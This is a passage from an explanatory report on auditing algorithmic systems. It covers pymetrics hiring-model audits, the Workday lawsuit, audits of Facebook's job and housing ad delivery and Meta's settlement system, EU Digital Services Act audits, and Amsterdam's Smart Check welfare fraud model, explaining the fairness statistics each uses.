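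The auditors did not examine the company's checks on models already in use, and this was the limit that mattered most later. They recognised that a model could pass before release and fail afterwards if past players did not resemble the applicants for a particular job. The company's promise to retest models on real applicants and withdraw any that failed partly reassured them, but no outsider had checked whether the company kept that promise.

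### Taking the client's money

Pymetrics paid $104,465 under its contract with Northeastern University. The auditors took several steps to limit the company's influence. The money went to the university as a grant, and they report receiving all of it before delivering their findings. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. They kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they had the final say over the text.

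The team also put the contract and budget online. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* page includes his promise not to work for a competitor. The contract made the last third of the fee due within 30 days of a "Completion Date", so readers have to rely mainly on the auditors' account of whether payment came before or after they delivered their findings.

Wilson and colleagues defended taking payment. They argued that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few researchers or journalists could afford to do them, and universities would rely on the free labour of graduate students. This is a fair argument, and the safeguards were stronger than those in many commercial audits. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results, and the auditors wrote a separate final report on their own.

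The agreed scope probably affected the outcome more than the money did. An auditor can answer the agreed question honestly and still leave out the one that matters most to applicants, which in this case was how the models treated them once employers began using them.

### Results from real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. That period includes the summer of the first audit.

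The company gave the researchers the data under an agreement that did not allow it to edit or veto the research. It had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could require only the removal of confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could start repairs and have the paper record those repairs, though the published version mentions none. The researchers' access ended in December 2025 and they may not share the data, so nobody else can easily rerun the analysis.

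The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection. Some employers used finer categories, and the researchers did not know whom employers hired. But positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to read those the software had not recommended.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference had to be statistically significant, meaning that it was unlikely to be due to chance. They tested significance with the formula

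z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom half of the formula is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce. If a tool treats two groups alike, z will reach 1.96 in only about one test in 20.

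The significance test prevents a single applicant from deciding the result. The tool in the earlier example selected 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, narrowly failing the four-fifths rule, but z is only 1.57. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 4.9, and the tool would meet both conditions for adverse impact.

### Pooled results and results for each job

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis and reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, because an applicant competes for a particular job and doesn't benefit from a good ratio in other jobs.

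Pooling can hide a problem. In an invented example, an employer uses a tool to fill warehouse and finance jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each type of job.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for the less selected group | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50/70 = 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 2.8 |
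| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The tool disadvantages group A in the warehouse and group B in finance. Both differences are significant, but they cancel out when the employer combines the results for the two jobs.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, in both groups. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the job with the 30% rate, but only 20 of 100 in group B do, the pooled rates are 36% and 54%, and the ratio is 0.67. A vendor with a poor pooled ratio could therefore have a good defence.

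The results for pymetrics looked much worse when each position was analyzed separately. The table gives the number of positions with adverse impact before and after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
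| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, a figure that led Fortune's (2026) report. The software recommended many of the people who applied for those positions, so the figure isn't the share of Black applicants it wrongly rejected. The researchers calculated that the software would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people if it had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group. That is 29 of every 100 Black applications to these positions, and about 7 of every 100 Black applications overall.

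Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. But when race and sex were combined, which the first auditors had agreed not to do, positions with adverse impact against Black women received 44% of Black women's applications.

Bommasani and colleagues could not determine why models designed to pass the four-fifths rule failed it in use. The most likely explanation is that job applicants differed from the past players in the company's test, as the first auditors had worried they might. A model that barely passed before release could also fail after a small change in the mix of applicants. The company may have later retested and withdrawn some of the 82 models, in which case its safeguard worked, but only after the models had scored real applicants.

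The company's procedure did call for testing each job separately. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' final report, quotes a manual that tells staff to select and test the data for one position and location, then repeat the steps for the next. The example in New York City's rules, however, seems to combine a vendor's data from several employers before calculating any ratios, so an auditor who follows it could miss this kind of problem. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the auditing firm BABL AI examines the tool each year under the city's law.

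Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games picked good workers, so their results don't settle whether an employer could defend the test as job-related.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

If all 772 models had treated Black applicants the same as everyone else, about 39 would still have reached z = 1.96 by luck, though some of those would have had ratios above 0.8. The researchers used a standard remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It starts with each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the tool treats the groups alike. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

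p ≤ 0.05 × k/m,

where k is its place in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those above it count as findings. With 772 tests, the 100th p-value would have to be 0.0065 or less, a much stricter standard than the usual 0.05.

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%, or about 4 of the 82 positions. It also removed 54 positions from the uncorrected count of 136. Many of those 54 probably have a real gap, but the evidence for each is weaker. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

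Small samples also make the test conservative. The researchers required at least 30 applicants of known race. If 30 Black and 300 white applicants apply for a position and the software recommends 58% of the white applicants, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. The impact ratio would then be about 0.67, so the test would not count a ratio of 0.75 in the same position.

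### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

The data do not record race for 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The company had told the first auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, so many of the missing answers probably come from employers that did not allow the question.

The 10.6% figure therefore describes only the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, fewer than half of the 1,746. The rate in the other 974 is unknown. The researchers expect that they have underestimated total adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of positions, because some of the 974 are likely to have had adverse impact too, although testing more positions would also make the correction stricter. The percentage could rise or fall, since employers that collect data on race may be more careful about bias than those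 that don't, or may hire for different kinds of jobs.

Missing answers can also distort the ratio within a position, as in New York's audits, if applicants who leave the question blank do better or worse than those who answer it. The researchers chose not to guess anyone's race, and they had no applicant names to guess from.

### One vendor, many rejections

When many employers buy from the same vendor, its software can reject the same person repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried those results into every application that used the software during that period. Different employers usually had different models, but 42 models served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies with the same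 model got the same score from both.

Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if every decision were independent and every position equally selective, about 0.418⁴, or 3%, of those who applied to four would have been rejected from all four. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate.

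For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to large US employers. Fictitious applicants who shared a name and other characteristics were rejected everywhere about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. They suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore be specific to software from a single vendor.

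This part of the study is less convincing than the results on race. The earlier experimenters made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant will fail repeatedly even if ten recruiters judge the applications independently. Some of the excess must come from these differences, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Following the same real people through employers that use different vendors would provide stronger evidence.

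The number of people affected was also small in this dataset. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position that used the software, and 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% amounts to roughly 21 people. The concern is greater for a vendor with a larger market share.

In a simulation, the researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applicants who chose among positions that shared applicants with their own. These people needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

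### Who answers for the result

Northeastern University notes that Marketplace, an American radio programme, could not reach pymetrics for comment on the 2026 study before its report came out. The study does not name the 82 positions or the employers, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to tell whether she applied for one of those positions. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider making researcher access compulsory.

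Courts are still deciding whether a vendor can be liable. The leading US case, Mobley v. Workday, concerns a different company, whose software helps more than 11,500 organisations manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. Appalach AI's *Workday AI Hiring Class Action* reports that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting him, although Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI.

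Workday argues that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. The court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge accepted another theory, that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This matters for any vendor whose software screens out applicants before a person sees them.

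Mobley and the other applicants won most of the procedural rulings in 2026. In March Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim that the software had a disparate impact on older applicants, though she trimmed some other claims. In June she let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age decision early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The claims can go ahead, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

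The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

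The second claim, if accurate, is a serious problem for the applicants, but matching descriptions of rejection don't show that rejection rates were the same. Comparing the rates would require the kind of linked records that pymetrics gave to researchers. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case did not include it.

Workday also argues that a court could judge its role only one job at a time, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The pymetrics study gives some support for examining jobs separately, since patterns in individual positions did not show in its pooled figures. But the researchers could examine each position only because they had the records of millions of applicants in one place. An applicant suing alone over one job would be unlikely to get those records. Judge Lin will hear both of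 Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

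## Facebook's delivery of job and housing adverts

Audits of hiring software begin with people who applied, so they miss anyone who never heard about the job. Two separate choices determine who sees a job advert on Facebook. The employer chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. Few employers can afford to reach everyone in that audience, so Facebook chooses which of those people see the advert. Researchers call the employer's choice targeting and Facebook's choice delivery.

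Critics first focused on how advertisers targeted users. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought housing adverts that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". After several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to target adverts for housing, jobs or credit. Ali, Korolova and colleagues pointed out in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that these limits do not restrict delivery, which is Facebook's choice of who in the target audience sees an advert. The limits may even make delivery more influential, because a broader target audience gives Facebook more people to choose from.

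Delivery works through an auction. Whenever there is space for an advert on a user's screen, Facebook compares the adverts aimed at that user and shows the one with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

Facebook usually sets the bid for the advertiser, within a budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. If the software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an advert for a forestry job, that advert will win more auctions to be shown to men, even if the employer wants to reach both equally.

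### The same audience for every advert

To isolate the effect of delivery, Ali and colleagues ran sets of adverts at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding settings, varying only the content and the link. If more women than men were online, or rival advertisers were bidding more for women, this affected every advert in a set equally, so it could not explain a difference between them. The researchers spent more than $8,500 and needed only the black-box access that any paying advertiser has.

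Facebook told advertisers how many men and women saw an advert, but not viewers' race. To estimate it, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race and address. They uploaded the details of white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and Black voters from another, including Charlotte, and targeted only those people. Facebook reported viewers by region, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of viewers were somewhere else, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, and the researchers left them out.

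The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different images for each. The audience for lumberjack adverts was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75% Black. Among the housing adverts, white users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses for sale.

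The racial figures are more reliable for housing than for jobs. The researchers ran each housing advert twice, swapping the regions from which they drew Black and white voters, so that local interest in cheap houses would not be mistaken for a racial difference. They used only one arrangement for the job adverts, so part of the racial gap could reflect regional differences, such as more interest in taxi work in Charlotte than in Raleigh. The figures for men and women don't have this problem.

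Other experiments helped to explain the skew. The audience for the same advert was more than 55% male on a very low daily budget and less than 45% male on a high one, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. The advert's content, especially its image, mattered much more. The researchers took photographs that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "male" images and 45% male for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images and predicted who would respond.

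Ali and colleagues tested only their own adverts, so their figures do not show how skewed the delivery of job adverts is in general. They also did not claim that every skew was discrimination.

### Similar jobs with different workforces

Facebook could have answered that more men than women were qualified to fell trees. US employment law permits some preferences based on qualifications a job genuinely requires, though it is unclear whether that law covers advertising platforms. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, avoided this defence by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies or in industries with different shares of women.

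| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver groceries for Instacart can generally deliver pizza for Domino's, so if a platform shows the Instacart advert to a larger share of women, a difference in qualifications is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers ran each pair of adverts three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, using real vacancies and neutral wording. They tested the differences with the same z formula as the pymetrics study.

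On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight showed none and the ninth was barely significant. The researchers then asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible, rather than to the people most likely to apply. The gaps shrank, but for each job at least two of the three runs still showed a significant skew. An employer who asks Facebook to favour likely applicants therefore probably adds to the skew but isn't its only cause.

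The LinkedIn result rules out a skew as large as Facebook's, but not a small one. In one run, women accounted for 233 of 474 impressions (showings to a user) of the Domino's advert, or 49%, and 232 of 426 for Instacart, or 54%. That difference has a z-score of 1.59, below the 1.96 needed for significance, but the same gap with twice as many impressions would have reached it. The sex of more than 40% of the viewers in this run was also unknown, because the researchers inferred sex from location, and LinkedIn hid the location of viewers in counties with very few of them.

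### The settlement and Meta's new system

In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused it of violating the Fair Housing Act. Claims Journal (2022) reports that Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. The sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement also required substantial changes to its advertising system. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing adverts, remove targeting options related to protected groups, and build a system to correct delivery.

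Meta launched the Variance Reduction System in early 2023. It compares the people who see a housing advert with the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivered share |,

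where Σ means adding up over all the groups. A group's eligible share is its share of all advert impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of impressions of this particular advert. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. In other words, a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. (Statisticians use the word variance for something else.)

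While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures this figure and raises or lowers the bids for different users to bring the two sets of shares closer together. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates their race from their surname and postcode. The model that adjusts the bids uses the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the user, but doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

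The settlement's targets specify what percentage of housing adverts must stay within a given variance.

| Variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

A variance limit of 10% is quite loose. In the example above, men saw the advert at 0.67 times the rate for women (0.4/0.6), which would fail the four-fifths rule. The limit is even looser for small groups. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience and white users 60%, but they receive 2% and 70% of the impressions, while other groups receive exactly their share. The variance is again 10%, so the advert counts towards the target, although Black users saw it at a sixth of the expected rate.

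### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends the firm each housing advert's impressions by group and its own calculation of variance. Guidehouse repeats the calculation and compares the results with the targets. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had verified the company's compliance.

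This second-party audit was narrow. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test adverts, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but could do little to check the counts. It also received no information about what the adverts cost.

Imana and colleagues (2025) identified problems that such a review would miss. The targets count impressions instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as having no variance by sex. They also give every advert equal weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 79% of the total. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers showed that the terms would allow this, but not that Meta had done it.

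They also tested the system themselves by running each advert twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. They used adverts for other things, such as a hair product and golf, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing adverts. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system.

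This is good evidence that the system changes delivery, but weaker evidence that it reaches the right target. The researchers could not see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had used the system. That assumes the system works on average, so the test mainly shows that it makes audiences more consistent.

Meta's system for making delivery more equal cut the number of people an advert reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost per person by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, both groups saw it less, which researchers call levelling down. These losses were avoidable, because an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

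Meta had voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement's targets did not apply. The hair advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. This was only one advert shown to three audiences, but it suggests the correction was much weaker for jobs than for housing, even though the 2021 audit had found a skew in job adverts that qualifications could not explain.

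Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the parties or the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or send data to a reviewer, though the Fair Housing Act still applies. Outsiders could check whether the system still works by repeating the 2025 test, which budgeted $20 for each advert in 36 pairs, or $1,440 in total.

### Obstacles to outside audits

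Buying adverts keeps an auditor within a platform's rules, which usually forbid test accounts. But it limits the auditor to what they can learn from the statistics that the platform gives advertisers. The 2021 audit also cost nearly $5,000 in adverts and took several months of work.

Detailed statistics help auditors but can reveal who saw an advert, so platforms withhold some of them to protect users' privacy. But crude limits can spoil an audit without protecting anyone. Imana and colleagues, for example, got past LinkedIn's rule against reporting audiences smaller than 300 by combining several queries. They recommend differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to statistics, because auditors can allow for the noise in their analysis.

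Researchers who did need test accounts also used to face a legal risk. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had no authorisation to use it, and so had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers including Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, challenged the law in court because they wanted to test job sites with fictitious profiles. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly the following year, in Van Buren v. United States.

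The 2020 ruling does not bind other courts, and a platform can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting adverts through a browser extension that volunteers installed. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread, and offered a replacement only to researchers whose applications it approved.

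### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union makes the decision for the largest platforms. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. These include services run by Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and Temu. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the list.

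Each of these companies must assess the systemic risks of its service, take steps to reduce them and undergo an independent audit every year. Systemic risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to elections, public security, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. They also include harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, so a delivery system that kept job adverts from women could count as a systemic risk. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch had reproduced Ali and colleagues' findings with European users by 2020.

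The platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit, so these are also second-party audits. But the act sets conditions. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor cannot sell the platform other services related to what is being audited in the year before or after the audit, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform must make them or explain in writing why it will not.

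At least one auditor has failed its client. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). In New York, by contrast, researchers found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a hiring tool. But Pornhub's repeated refusal also shows that an auditor cannot make a client change.

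Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports compare a company's conduct with its obligations but do not address whether the company is keeping users safe. Much of what the companies publish is also hard to interpret. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform or a small part of it.

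Meta's scam adverts show more clearly that reporting a risk does not necessarily reduce it. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) that millions of deceptive adverts had received billions of impressions in the EU. It provisionally concluded that Meta had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. The risk had remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

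### How researchers obtain data

Article 40 of the act gives independent researchers a way to investigate what an audit leaves out. They can ask the platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and reaction counts. To get internal data, they apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or efforts to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

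This could solve the main problem in the advert audits. Ali and colleagues had to infer race from regions, and the 2025 study relied on guesses about the eligible shares, although Meta held the relevant figures. But the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, if it proposes an alternative. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a summary of a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller, the media researcher Axel Bruns describes the provision as helpful but imperfect.

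### Fines and the platforms' objections

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge to that decision. In 2026 the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million and then its rival AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far (Corder, 2026). The AliExpress case is more relevant to auditing because the company's failings included a poor assessment of the risk from illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

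Companies have also gone to court over whether the strictest rules apply to them and how much they must disclose. Peers reports that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost challenges to their inclusion on the list and have appealed. Amazon briefly won a delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned it.

Platforms have had more success objecting to cost, at least to the annual fee they pay the Commission for supervision, which is separate from what they pay auditors. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The ruling left in place the duties to pay a fee and undergo audits. Cost is also a weak objection to audits for companies of this size, since university researchers tested Meta's delivery system with adverts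 costing less than $1,500.

The cases against X, AliExpress and Meta concerned transparency, unsafe goods and scams. None of them dealt with whether men and women see the same job adverts.

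## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model

Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the public learned in 2019 that officials had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of claimants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

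Other Dutch scoring systems then came under scrutiny. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how more than a hundred municipalities had rated benefit recipients for two decades with a crude program called the fraud scorecard, whose risk factors included sex, parenthood and neighbourhood. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes a discriminatory system for detecting fraud by students. Officials who wanted a new scoring system now had to show that they had looked for bias. Amsterdam, which had used the scorecard, began designing a new system, Smart Check, in 2019.

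Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023. The city agreed immediately, though the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Lighthouse investigated with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required trusting the city's numbers, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

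### What the model predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find errors more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

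The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The score used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score.

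The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which of these cases were worth investigating had involved subjective judgement, so the model could learn the habits of past staff along with real signs of error.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
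|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The argument over COMPAS involved the same kind of conflict. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

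That is a reasonable aim, but the measure understates the difference for applicants with sound applications. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications in the data warranted investigation. Sound applications therefore made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, and the wrong flags were concentrated on that smaller share. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

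### The first bias and the correction

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model's inputs had not prevented this bias, probably because other inputs were correlated with nationality. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

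The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A common method gives each investigation-worthy case a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 if it is Western and 50/60 = 0.83 if it is non-Western, and swaps the two weights for the other cases. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to treat traits common in the non-Western group as warning signs.

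This nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could still hide bias against a smaller group, such as migrant women.

### What happened in the live pilot

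The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model in a 2023 pilot that began in April or June (sources disagree). According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

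The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the counts behind its analysis, while the city's summary contains no figures.

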